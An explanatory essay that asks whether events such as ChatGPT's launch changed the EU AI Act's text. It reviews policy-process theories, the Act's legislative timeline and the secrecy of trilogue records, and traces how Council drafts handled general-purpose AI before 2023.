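# Which AI incidents changed the text of the EU AI Act

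## Focusing events and the making of the AI Act

The EU AI Act is a European Union law that sets rules for selling and using artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the European Parliament and the member states' governments negotiated over it until December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, followed in June 2026. Around those years, OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers and executives signed open letters about the dangers of advanced AI, scandals broke over facial recognition and Dutch childcare benefits, and users of the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people. Judging whether any of these events shaped parts of the law requires understanding how events can affect legislation, which political scientists have studied for forty years.

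### What counts as a focusing event

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He used it loosely. Problems often need a push before officials notice them, and for Kingdon the push could be a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or something a policymaker has lived through. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, call that definition imprecise and prefer a narrower one by Thomas Birkland, who worked it out in the 1990s. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In short, a focusing event is a sudden, rare event that reveals harm or possible harm and reaches the public and policymakers at about the same time. Birkland's full definition has five parts:

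- The event is sudden. An earthquake gives no warning and a hurricane gives a few days.
- It is relatively rare. Events that become frequent may stop drawing attention.
- It does harm, or it reveals that harm could come later.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or on a "community of interest", meaning a group of people with a common stake.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it almost simultaneously, so that officials get no head start in deciding what it means.

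Birkland calls any event that fits the definition a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will draw. He looks for its effects over the following two years.

DeLeo and colleagues applied the criteria to COVID-19, which commentators widely called a focusing event. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it failed on suddenness because it spread over weeks, on concentration because it struck the whole world, and on simultaneity because American health officials knew of it at least a week before the general public did. It still drew more attention than any earlier outbreak in their data, which covered 25 years of the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times*, and the US Congress passed eleven laws in response within about six months. So an event can fail most of the criteria and still dominate the agenda. However, those laws funded relief and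 testing, and DeLeo and colleagues found nothing in them meant to prevent the next pandemic.

That gap between attention and lasting change matters for the AI Act because Birkland's theory is mainly about attention. In his early work, he measured how much the agenda grew after an event and paid little attention to what people said about it. Birkland (2019) states in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that an event does not guarantee policy change, though it can break a deadlock or speed up a trend. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. School shootings mostly have not had that effect. After the 1999 Columbine shooting, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, parents and school funding, among many other things. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which it had the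 power to enact and could agree on. The claim that an event changed the wording of a statute therefore goes well beyond Birkland's theory.

Birkland has also revised his earlier view that a disaster narrows debate by exposing the cause of a problem. In the 2019 paper, he expects a disaster to first increase the number of proposed explanations and remedies, most of which time and politics later rule out. His main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hijackers got weapons past airport screening and then got through unlocked cockpit doors, but the debate that followed covered almost every existing concern about aviation security. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks, and the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years.

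### Kingdon's policy window

Kingdon's theory explains why those wish lists were ready in advance. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the theory to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon turned this into three streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention, and statistics, feedback on existing programmes and focusing events help them get it. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of the public mood, interest-group pressure and the party balance.

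Problems, ready-made proposals and political will usually develop separately. A policy window is a short period in which all three coincide, making change possible. Someone still has to connect them, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, assign this role to "policy entrepreneurs", people who put time, energy and resources into a favoured proposal and present it as the answer to whatever problem has just come up. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that attention may shift dramatically, but policy changes only when policymakers are willing and able to solve the problem.

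On Kingdon's account, a clause that enters a draft through a policy window should be older than the event that opened the window, and it should be added quickly, before attention fades. An earlier version of a clause is therefore consistent with his account, but it is evidence against the more popular view that the event gives lawmakers the idea.

Kingdon's theory is difficult to apply here because it explains how an issue gets onto the agenda, and AI regulation was already on the European agenda when ChatGPT appeared. A full draft had existed for nineteen months, and the events of 2022 and 2023 fell in the middle of the drafting. Kingdon also based his theory on interviews about health care and transport in Washington. Scholars have since extended it to decision-making and the EU, but the cases have to show whether a window can open within a negotiation, for one clause rather than the whole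 law.

### The rival account: advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s, partly because they thought policy studies covered too short a period. An advocacy coalition is a set of officials, politicians, companies, researchers and campaigners who share policy beliefs and work together for years. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, report that a policy field usually contains one to five coalitions and advise researchers to follow a field for at least ten years.

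The framework sorts beliefs by depth. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much to trust the state. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a particular field, such as whether the police should ever scan faces in a public square. Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as a deadline or a reporting form. Coalitions give up secondary beliefs before they admit a weakness in the policy core, and on major disputes the line-up of allies and opponents should hold for about a decade. In the framework, a law is the winning side's beliefs put into practice, so it has the same layers. A change to a law's policy core counts as major, and any lesser change counts as minor.

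In the framework's original version, a significant disturbance from outside the field was "necessary, but not sufficient" for major change. By 2007 the framework had four paths to such change: an event outside the field, an event within it, learning, and a negotiated agreement. An agreement is most likely when both sides find the existing situation unbearable and have nowhere else to take their case. None of the four is enough alone, because a coalition still has to exploit the opening. An event probably helps by redistributing the resources coalitions use, such as public opinion, money, information and legal authority.

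The framework is hard to refute because almost any policy change will fit one of its four paths. Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues observe in *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change* that most studies that apply the framework to policy change describe a single case and confirm one or more of the paths. The evidence on whether coalitions are stable is mixed, and Weible and Nohrstedt cite studies in which members defected.

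Kingdon and Sabatier both expect policy to draw on old proposals and both allow events to play a part, but they differ on what decides the outcome. For Kingdon, it depends largely on timing, and a proposal that misses its window may be lost for years. In Sabatier's coalition framework, it depends mostly on the balance between organised camps, and an event matters to the extent that it shifts that balance. If one camp already had the votes for a clause it had always wanted, the event may have contributed only a talking point.

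### Does the launch of ChatGPT qualify?

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release is the event most closely associated with the Act, but it only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

The launch of ChatGPT was sudden enough to count as a focusing event. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) describes the technology as reaching "a fever pitch" afterward. Officials in Brussels learned of the chatbot at the same time as the public, so it meets the criterion of simultaneity, which COVID-19 did not. Whether the launch was rare depends on what one counts, because companies launch software every day but very few launches change what the public thinks computers can do.

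The harm criterion is harder to meet, because the launch of ChatGPT injured nobody immediately. Birkland's wording includes events that only reveal possible harm, and one of his own cases, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. But a partial meltdown shows fairly plainly what could go wrong next time, whereas a chatbot that writes passable essays does not. Somebody had to argue that ChatGPT foreshadowed mass disinformation or something worse, and others could see it as good news. The nuclear industry presented even Three Mile Island as good news, telling Congress that the accident proved its safety systems worked. The possible harms of ChatGPT also did not fall on any definable place or group, so the launch does not meet the fourth criterion.

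A company's own product launch fits the definition in Birkland's later paper even less well. He reserves the term "focusing event" for unexpected events outside the control of the main players in a field, which such a launch plainly is not. He also distinguishes these events from technological changes that look abrupt but have built up over time.

Kingdon's looser definition, which includes symbols, suits ChatGPT better. His example of a symbol is the CAT scanner, a hospital imaging device that came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Kingdon thought that such symbols catch on because they capture something people already sense, and that they reinforce a development already under way more than they start one. ChatGPT looks like a borderline focusing event by Birkland's 1997 standard and a good example of a symbol in Kingdon's sense. If so, EU lawmakers should have been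 working on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks, before the launch, and they were. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a summary of the legislative file, the governments' negotiating position, which ministers adopted six days after ChatGPT came out, already contained provisions on the subject.

### How the EU makes a regulation

The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies and authorities in every member state without national laws to carry it out. Only the Commission, the EU's executive, may propose a regulation. The Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, have equal powers over the text. Formally, each may read it twice, and if they still disagree, a conciliation committee seeks a joint version for a third and final vote. In practice, negotiators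 from the Parliament, Council and Commission try to agree on a text beforehand in closed meetings called trilogues. They settled the AI Act this way, and it didn't need a second reading.

Before trilogues can start, the Council and the Parliament each need a position. The Council's is called a general approach. In the Parliament, the internal market and civil liberties committees jointly led work on the AI Act. Their rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through the Parliament, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The full Parliament then voted on the committees' text.

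The member state that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for it, on a mandate from Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors. For example, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note sent to Coreper on 24 November 2023, the presidency asked the ambassadors six questions, each about how far they would compromise on a disputed point. One concerned the fundamental rights impact assessment, a check on how a high-risk AI system would affect people's rights. The Parliament wanted users of such systems to carry out this assessment, but the Council's position contained no such duty. The presidency told the ambassadors that there would be no overall deal without some form of the duty, and proposed a light version.

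The four-column document, the working table of the trilogues, is attached to the note. It sets the Commission, Parliament and Council texts beside the draft agreement, row by row, with settled wording in green and wording still under negotiation in red. A further column holds the presidency's compromise proposals. Many cells in the draft agreement are labelled with the institution whose wording prevailed, so the document is unusually good evidence of where a sentence in the Act came from.

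Much of the Act's text changed without any event to prompt it. The Council wanted companies to be able to test high-risk AI on the public, outside supervised trial schemes, for up to twelve months. A Council note of 17 October 2023 cuts this to six months, with a possible extension of six more, as one of several safeguards meant to win over the Parliament. Ordinary bargaining fully explains the change. Any claim that an event changed the text has to take this constant revision into account.

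A change's place in the law matters as much as its wording. Articles contain the rules themselves: bans, duties, powers and fines. Annexes contain lists and technical detail that the articles rely on. Annex III of the AI Act, for example, lists the uses that count as high-risk, so adding one line there can bring a whole industry under the strictest duties. Recitals are numbered paragraphs before the articles that give reasons and guide interpretation. They impose no duties by themselves, so an event that changed only a recital may not have changed anyone's obligations. A recital can still narrow or widen an article, however. The 2021 proposal banned certain systems that someone deploys "in order to" distort a person's behaviour, and a recital added that this intention may not be presumed where the distortion stems from factors outside the provider's or user's control.

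### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission built its proposal on product safety law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the wording to a 2008 decision on the marketing of products, and the main enforcers, "market surveillance authorities", come from the same tradition. The legal basis was the EU's power to harmonise national laws for the internal market. Rules in product law depend on what a product is for, and the proposal likewise based its rules on what an AI system is used for. Software that ranks job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter using a similar technique would face none.

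The uses fell into four tiers of risk:

- Unacceptable risk (Title II). The proposal banned two kinds of manipulative system and "social scoring" by public authorities. It also banned the police from using live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places, but with exceptions.
- High risk (Title III). Providers could sell these systems only after meeting requirements on matters such as risk management, testing and training data.
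- Limited risk (Title IV). Here the duty was openness: people should know when they are dealing with a machine, when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, and when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, that is, realistic content that AI has generated or altered.
- Minimal risk (Title IX). Everything else stayed free of new duties, with encouragement to adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

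Such a scheme is hard to apply to a system with no particular use. In 2021, for example, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that a vendor could avoid the ban on manipulation by selling a general-purpose system and leaving the customer to configure it.

Some of the disputes over the tiers predated the proposal. The Commission set up an expert group on AI in 2018, and members soon said industry pressure had led the group to drop the phrase "red lines" from its recommendations. A leaked draft of the Commission's 2020 white paper included a moratorium on facial recognition, but the published version left it out. The argument over bans had thus been running for years before any of the events of 2022 and 2023, which is roughly what the coalition framework predicts. This is thin evidence for coalitions, though, because it shows a dispute but little about who was working with whom.

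### From proposal to law

The two notes from the Council of the European Union give the dates and results of the first four trilogues. The Council's *Timeline* and the Parliament's summary cover most of the other stages, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives the date of the committee vote.

| Date | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Proposal | The Commission published its draft. |
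| 6 December 2022 | General approach | The Council adopted its position unanimously. |
| 11 May 2023 | Committee vote | The Parliament's two lead committees approved their text. |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position; first trilogue | The full Parliament voted, and talks opened the same day with each side's priorities. |
| 18 July 2023 | Second trilogue | Negotiators agreed some less controversial parts and most of the measures to support innovation. |
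| 2–3 October 2023 | Third trilogue | They settled more of the easier parts but failed to agree on the law's scope or on which systems are high-risk. |
| 24 October 2023 | Fourth trilogue | They agreed how to classify high-risk systems. General-purpose AI, bans and policing stayed open. |
| 6–9 December 2023 | Fifth trilogue | Three days of talks ended in a provisional agreement. |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament's approval | Members voted 523 to 46 in favour, with 49 abstentions. |
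| 21 May 2024 | Council's approval | Ministers gave the final consent. |
| 13 June 2024 | Signature | The Parliament and the Council signed the Act. |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication | The text appeared in the EU's Official Journal. |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | The Act became law, with most duties to apply later. |

The Council dates the political deal to 9 December 2023, while a list from the European Parliament (2024) puts it on 8 December.

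Timing partly determined which institution could respond to which event. When ChatGPT appeared, the Council was days from fixing its position, while the Parliament's committees had more than five months of drafting ahead of them, so the Parliament was the natural place for a response during that period. From June 2023, any new idea had to be agreed in trilogue, where the Council presidency needed Coreper's consent to change its position. After the deal of December 2023, the institutions mainly had to tidy the text and vote on it. An event in 2024 or 2025 could not alter the Act until the Commission proposed to reopen it, as it did with the Digital Omnibus in November 2025.

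## How to tell whether an event changed a legal text

To find out whether an event changed the AI Act, one can compare the last draft before it with the first draft after it. This only works if the dates are right. For example, ChatGPT cannot explain the contents of the Council's general approach, even though ministers adopted it just after the chatbot's launch. *AI Act Synopsis* (Smiljanic and Block, 2023), a side-by-side edition of the three institutions' texts, dates the document to 25 November 2022, five days before the launch.

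### The records and their gaps

Drafts show what changed. Finding out why takes other records, and the public can see some of these much more easily than others.

| Record | Contents | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Members' amendments | Wording that named members of the Parliament want | Yes |
| Committee compromises | Wording that merges rival amendments before a vote | Final versions, yes; earlier ones mostly through leaks |
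| Council presidency notes | Requests to the ambassadors for room to bargain, often with draft wording | Often only later, or through leaks |
| Coreper mandates | The position and concessions that the ambassadors accept | Opening mandates, yes; later changes mostly through presidency notes |
| Council working papers | Governments' written comments on drafts, among other things | Often only on request |
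| Four-column documents | The three institutions' texts and the draft agreement | On request, often late, or through leaks |
| The trilogue talks | What the negotiators say to each other | No, and there is no public transcript |

The European Parliament's work on the AI Act is easier to follow because the Parliament publishes the committee report, debates, votes and adopted texts. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of Parliament member Axel Voss, gathered the official drafts in one collection, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Documents* reproduces. Each amendment lists the members who tabled it, but a committee compromise may combine a dozen amendments, and the finished text does not show who insisted on which words.

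Presidency notes are the best source for the Council's side. Most are marked LIMITE, which means that the public register lists them but doesn't give access to the text. The notes of October and November 2023 are now open. Two others became public through the news outlet Table.Media, one from 10 July 2023 and one from 17 April 2026 on the Digital Omnibus. In the later note, the Council put five questions to the ambassadors. One concerned the deadline for companies to make existing systems label their output as AI-generated. The Commission and the Council gave them until 2 February 2027, while the Parliament wanted 2 November 2026.

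Such a note records what the presidency asked for, but usually not how each government answered. Coreper meets behind closed doors. El Harch, in *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures*, writes that working papers are often the only written evidence of what individual governments wanted. A note may also describe an idea that has not yet been drafted as legal text. In October 2023, for example, the Council of the European Union gave ambassadors "landing zones", or possible areas of agreement, on foundation models and on the bans, but no proposed wording.

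Much of this secrecy is temporary. According to the *Council Annual Report on Access to Documents* (2026), the Council of the European Union added 21,336 legislative documents to its register in 2025. Fewer than one in ten were public when officials first circulated them, but 87.9% are public now. Someone studying the Act today can therefore read far more Council documents than a journalist could in 2023.

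The four-column documents of the AI Act became public in stages. In July 2023, Vranken asked the Parliament for the latest one on behalf of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying (*Trilogue AI Act*, 2023). Officials replied that a version dated 23 June was already on a committee web page, but that version predates the second trilogue and so most of the bargaining. The full draft agreement became public only through a leak on 22 January 2024. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reports that Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at Euractiv, posted an 892-page table, and that Laura Caroli, an adviser in the Parliament, shared a 258-page consolidated text shortly afterwards.

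Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets out the three institutions' texts in the same four-column format as the record of the talks, but an AI tool wrote its fourth column as a guess at a compromise. The first three columns are useful for comparison, but the fourth is not evidence of what negotiators agreed.

### *De Capitani v Parliament*

The public's right to see the fourth column comes largely from one court case. In April 2015, Emilio De Capitani, a former secretary of the Parliament's civil liberties committee, asked for the tables from trilogues still in progress. The Parliament refused because there were too many tables. De Capitani narrowed the request, and the Parliament found seven tables that matched. It released five in full but withheld the fourth column of the other two, which were about Europol, the EU's police agency.

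The Parliament argued that publication would expose its negotiators to public pressure and make the Council presidency warier of sharing information. It also argued that publication could mislead people, since in a trilogue "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the General Court annulled the refusal. It treated trilogues as part of lawmaking, noting the Parliament's estimate that 70 to 80% of EU laws pass through them. Parliament and Council then mostly adopt the result without substantial change. An institution therefore may not presume that the fourth column is secret. To withhold a particular document, it must explain how releasing it would seriously undermine its decision-making, and that risk must be reasonably foreseeable. The court found no evidence of unusual pressure in the Europol case, and it thought the public could easily understand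 that a draft may change.

The ruling still leaves large gaps. Someone has to request each document, and an institution may refuse with justification. The case concerned access to tables and gave nobody a right to attend the talks. Negotiators can also discuss wording before anyone enters it in the fourth column. The Parliament's team must report to its committee after a trilogue, but the Parliament told the judges that it had no uniform practice for these reports, and some are oral.

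Later judgments dealt with the Council's internal papers. *The Council must grant access to documents* (2023), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a ruling that the Council had wrongly withheld working-group documents on company accounts. In October 2025, the General Court overturned a refusal to release governments' comments on two asylum laws, but declined to make the Council publish other papers in its register. De Capitani has appealed.

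Documents often arrive too late to influence anything. LobbyControl's *Complaint to the European Ombudsman* (2023) concerns a request for the table on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology platforms. The German campaign group asked for the table in February 2022 and received the full version only after the talks had ended. In a case about such a delay, the European Ombudsman recorded the Parliament's explanation that it had to consult the other institutions, and that one of them was reluctant to release the table during negotiations.

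The same thing happened with the Digital Omnibus. De Capitani (2026) requested documents from that spring's trilogues, and the Parliament released the tables from 28 April and 6 May after the talks were over. It warned in its reply that the cells in the fourth column "cannot be considered as agreed by the co-legislators". That warning matters more than the delay when tracing a clause's history, because a sentence in that column may be one side's offer. In one of the Europol tables, for example, the column held the Council presidency's preliminary views and no compromise. Sentences from the fourth column therefore need checking against the agenda and later drafts.

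### Six questions for each case

The same six questions apply to every event and provision:

1. Was the provision absent from the last draft before the event? If it was already there, the event did not introduce it, though it may have saved it from deletion or made it stricter.
2. Did it appear in the next draft? The draft has to come from an institution that could still change its position. A long gap leaves more room for other causes.
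3. Do documents or negotiators name the event as the reason? A restricted note from before the deal is better evidence than a speech made after it.
4. Does the wording match a source tied to the event, such as an open letter or a court judgment? An unusual phrase in both is much stronger evidence than a shared subject.
5. Had anyone proposed it earlier? If so, the event did not supply the idea, but it may have opened a policy window for it.
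6. Did it reach the final law, and did it end up in an article, an annex or a recital?

Some answers matter much more than others, so they should not simply be added up. If the wording matches, it is also necessary to check who copied whom, because campaigners read leaked drafts too, and an open letter may repeat a phrase that officials wrote first.

### Four kinds of effect

The claim that an event changed a law can mean at least four things. The event may lead officials and journalists to discuss a subject more, or make a law or clause arrive sooner. It may also change the wording of the text or its strictness, meaning how much the law demands. Evidence of one effect does not establish the others.

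Attention is the easiest effect to show, but it is the weakest evidence that an event changed the text. An effect on speed is harder to show because lawmakers also hurry for other reasons, such as deadlines. In 2026, the ambassadors agreed their mandate on the Digital Omnibus on 13 March, the Parliament confirmed its own on 25 March, and trilogues began the next day. According to the April note by the Council of the European Union, they were rushing because governments wanted to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems before those rules were due to apply on 2 August.

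How much a rule's wording changed doesn't show how much stricter it became. The October 2023 note by the Council of the European Union has examples in the article on testing high-risk AI on the public. The Council's earlier text let a company begin a test unless the supervising authority objected within 30 days. The presidency's compromise required the authority's approval, but treated 45 days of silence as approval. Despite this substantial rewrite, a company whose authority never answered would wait only 15 days longer. Another condition said that people must be able to reverse *or* disregard the system's decisions. The presidency made it stricter by changing "or" to "and".

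### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists call this kind of investigation process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, which is evidence that helps to decide between explanations. It begins with good descriptions of the situation at particular moments, which a law's successive drafts provide. Palmiotto (2024), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, used process tracing to study fundamental rights in the AI Act. The Parliament won stronger safeguards in the trilogues, but the Council had the most decisive influence on policing, migration and national security. That is a reason to look at bargaining power before crediting an event with a change to the text.

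A hoop test checks a condition that an explanation must meet. If a murder suspect was abroad on the night of the crime, the test rules that suspect out. Being in town keeps the suspect under consideration but is weak evidence of guilt, because thousands of other people were there too. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would strongly support an explanation. A witness who saw the suspect holding a smoking gun is very strong evidence of guilt, but the lack of such a witness proves little. Collier lists two more tests, "straw in the wind" for weak clues and "doubly decisive" for evidence that confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. He advises against treating the four categories rigidly.

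The first of the six questions is a hoop test for the claim that an event introduced a provision. The question about earlier proposals is a hoop test for the stronger claim that the event gave lawmakers the idea. The questions about stated reasons and matching words are the most likely to produce smoking guns. A provision's appearance in the next draft is a weaker clue, because the text of the AI Act kept changing anyway. Checking whether the provision reached the final law shows whether the change lasted, but not what caused it.

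Gaps in the records affect some of these tests more than others. The main drafts are public, so a failed hoop test is usually reliable. But a negotiator may have cited an event in a closed meeting that left no written record, so the lack of a smoking gun should count only slightly against the claim that the event changed the text.

Rival explanations can also both be true. In a 2019 addendum, Collier cites the political scientist Sherry Zaks, who pointed out that evidence for one explanation does not always count against another. A coalition may have wanted a clause for years and still have needed an event to win the last few votes.

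### A worked example with invented numbers

Most evidence that an event changed a legal text is inconclusive. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much such evidence should shift an opinion. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose there are two accounts of a new clause. In one, an event caused it. In the other, a coalition would have secured it anyway. A researcher starts by giving each account a probability of 0.5, then finds a restricted presidency note that cites the event as the reason for the clause. The researcher puts the chance of finding such a note at 0.4 if the event caused the clause, and at 0.1 if it did not, since officials sometimes mention a famous event just to strengthen their case. The note is thus four times likelier under the first account, and the new probability that the event caused the clause is:

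(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8

Another researcher who knew that the coalition already had the votes might start with a probability of 0.2, and the same note would raise it only to 0.5. A second note of equal strength would raise the first researcher's probability from 0.8 to about 0.94, but only if its author had not copied the first note.

Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real clause. The example is useful mainly as a reminder to ask how likely the evidence would be if the event had made no difference. A 2023 speech that mentions ChatGPT is weak evidence, because politicians that year mentioned it in speeches on almost every AI topic.

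### Where the method can go wrong

Timing alone often cannot show which event changed a legal text, because events often coincide. In March 2023, while the Parliament's committees were still drafting, OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems, and Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT. A clause that first appeared that spring could owe something to any of these events or to none of them. The evidence has to come from the clause's wording and the stated reasons for it.

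Politicians' later accounts can also mislead. Negotiators can make themselves look responsive by saying that ChatGPT forced lawmakers to act, or far-sighted by saying that the rules were already on the way. They also know by then which events became famous, and may honestly remember them as more important than they seemed at the time. Documents written before the outcome was known deserve more weight, as do admissions that make the speaker look worse.

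The choice of cases can also bias the result. If a study includes only events that were followed by a change, events will seem influential whatever their real effect. Researchers can avoid this by choosing events for their prominence or the harm they revealed, before checking what happened to the text. The comparison also has to include prominent events after which the law stayed the same, and changes that no event preceded, such as the shorter time limit for testing AI on the public.

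## General-purpose AI in the drafts before ChatGPT

Three successive Council presidencies had dealt with general-purpose AI in their drafts by the time ChatGPT came out. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) says the popular story that ChatGPT surprised EU lawmakers and forced them to write rules for general-purpose AI is incomplete. Uuk has a stake in the answer as an employee of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for such rules, but the Council's drafts support this view.

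### The gap in the 2021 proposal

The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. Most of its duties depended on a system's "intended purpose", the use the provider has in mind and describes in its instructions. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares trying to cover general-purpose systems this way to fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

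If a recruitment company had adapted GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to rank job applicants, the use would have been high-risk under the draft Act, and somebody would have had to check the training data for bias. The company could not have inspected most of that data, and OpenAI, which knew the data, had not planned for the model to be used this way.

Several groups raised the problem in August 2021, when the Commission consulted the public on its proposal. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) wrote that it was unclear whether the developer of a general system or the company adapting it had to meet the requirements, and that this could create loopholes. They gave GPT-3 and DeepMind's MuZero as examples and urged the Commission to act "before these systems become more dominant in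 the market". They also suggested that the EU's public database of AI systems might one day need to record how much computing power was used to train each system, a measure the final Act uses for its compute threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (4 August 2021) used GPT-3 as an example of bias because the model had written sentences linking Muslims with shootings, bombs and murder. According to a reader's note on the paper, the institute asked for a "complete risk assessment of all of an AI system's intended uses" and wanted developers to assess foreseeable misuse too.

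### The Slovenian exemption

The Council took up the subject within four months, but its first draft let the developers off. Slovenia held the presidency in the second half of 2021. It asked governments in October for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 of them replied. The resulting redraft was on the agenda of the Council's telecommunications working party on 30 November 2021, exactly a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It contained a new Article 52a, with four paragraphs:

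- Selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself bring that system under the Act.
- Anyone who put such a system to a regulated use would count as its provider and take on the provider's duties.
- The same went for anyone who built it into another system with a regulated use, whether or not they modified it.
- Open-source systems would get the same treatment.

Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the legal reasoning in a new recital: general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Duties that depended on a purpose therefore could not apply to them. In the recruitment example, every duty would have fallen on the recruitment company.

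The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) presents the article as a clarification. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), written a week earlier, gives a practical reason for it. If another company builds general-purpose AI into its own system, the original developer may have little or no influence over whether that system complies. Neither document mentions an incident or a product. Uuk writes that Slovenia "floated the idea that GPAI might need its own treatment", which is true but puts the proposal in a favourable light, since the treatment was an exemption. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes the draft as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law.

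Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed EU AI Act*, at first welcomed the exemption, because they found it hard to see how anyone could assess a system's risks without knowing its use. But they objected that the draft tied the high-risk rules, but not the bans, to intended purpose, so it was unclear whether a system without a purpose could still break a ban. They also noted that the articles did not define "general purpose", and that the recital's examples were broad enough to cover software for making deepfakes. They concluded that regulators should monitor general-purpose systems even if the law exempted them from major requirements. They added that these systems might be the most efficient place to regulate, because so many other products derive from them.

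### The French reversal

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. Article 4a limited the developers' duties to those in Article 4b, apart from the Act's bans and transparency rules, which applied to everyone. Article 4a also covered pre-trained models that a customer would adapt, so OpenAI could not have avoided these duties by arguing that the recruitment company had adapted the model.

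Article 4b applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Its last paragraph required providers of general-purpose AI to read any reference to a system's intended purpose in the high-risk rules as its possible use in a high-risk system. Their duties therefore depended on how the system could be used, even if the developer did not intend that use.

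France's draft imposed only some of the high-risk duties. Developers would have to manage risks, meet standards for training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure. The draft left out automatic record-keeping and human oversight. Developers would check their own compliance without an outside assessor and, unlike other self-assessing companies, would not have to verify their quality management system. They would also have to give companies building on their systems the information those companies needed to comply, though they could protect trade secrets.

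Small and medium-sized firms were exempt from Article 4b. Larger firms could avoid its duties under Article 4c by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". It is unclear how much this exemption would have helped providers. A developer could claim it with one sentence in its terms of use, but almost any general-purpose system may be misused, so a strict regulator could have rejected nearly every exclusion.

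The Council of the EU's *Progress report* of 16 May 2022 describes the change as a way to share responsibilities fairly along the "value chain", the series of companies between a system's developer and its final user. Like the Slovenian report, it mentions no event. Governments discussed the draft the next day, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

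Campaigners had been making a similar argument. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, also from May 2022, cites a policy paper by ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI had warned that exempting developers would leave the whole burden on the users of their systems, many of them small businesses that might find compliance technically impossible. The institute proposed its own Articles 4a to 4c. It probably took the numbering from the Council rather than the other way round, since its paper mentions that the French presidency was already considering moving the article to 4a. The institute's definition of a general-purpose system also closely follows the Slovenian recital.

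The institute's proposal was also much stricter than France's. It would have required an outside body to take part in assessing every general-purpose system, with no exemption for small firms and no opt-out. Both proposals aimed to move duties to the developers, but they share no distinctive phrase that would show one borrowed from the other.

### The Czech drafts and the general approach

The Czech Republic held the Council presidency from July 2022. Its first discussion paper covered four disputed topics, none of them general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), dated 23 September, returned to the subject and changed Article 4b so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to general-purpose AI. Instead, the Commission would have to specify how they should apply in an implementing act, a set of detailed rules made under a power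 in the main law. It would first have to assess the impact in detail and consider technical feasibility and market developments.

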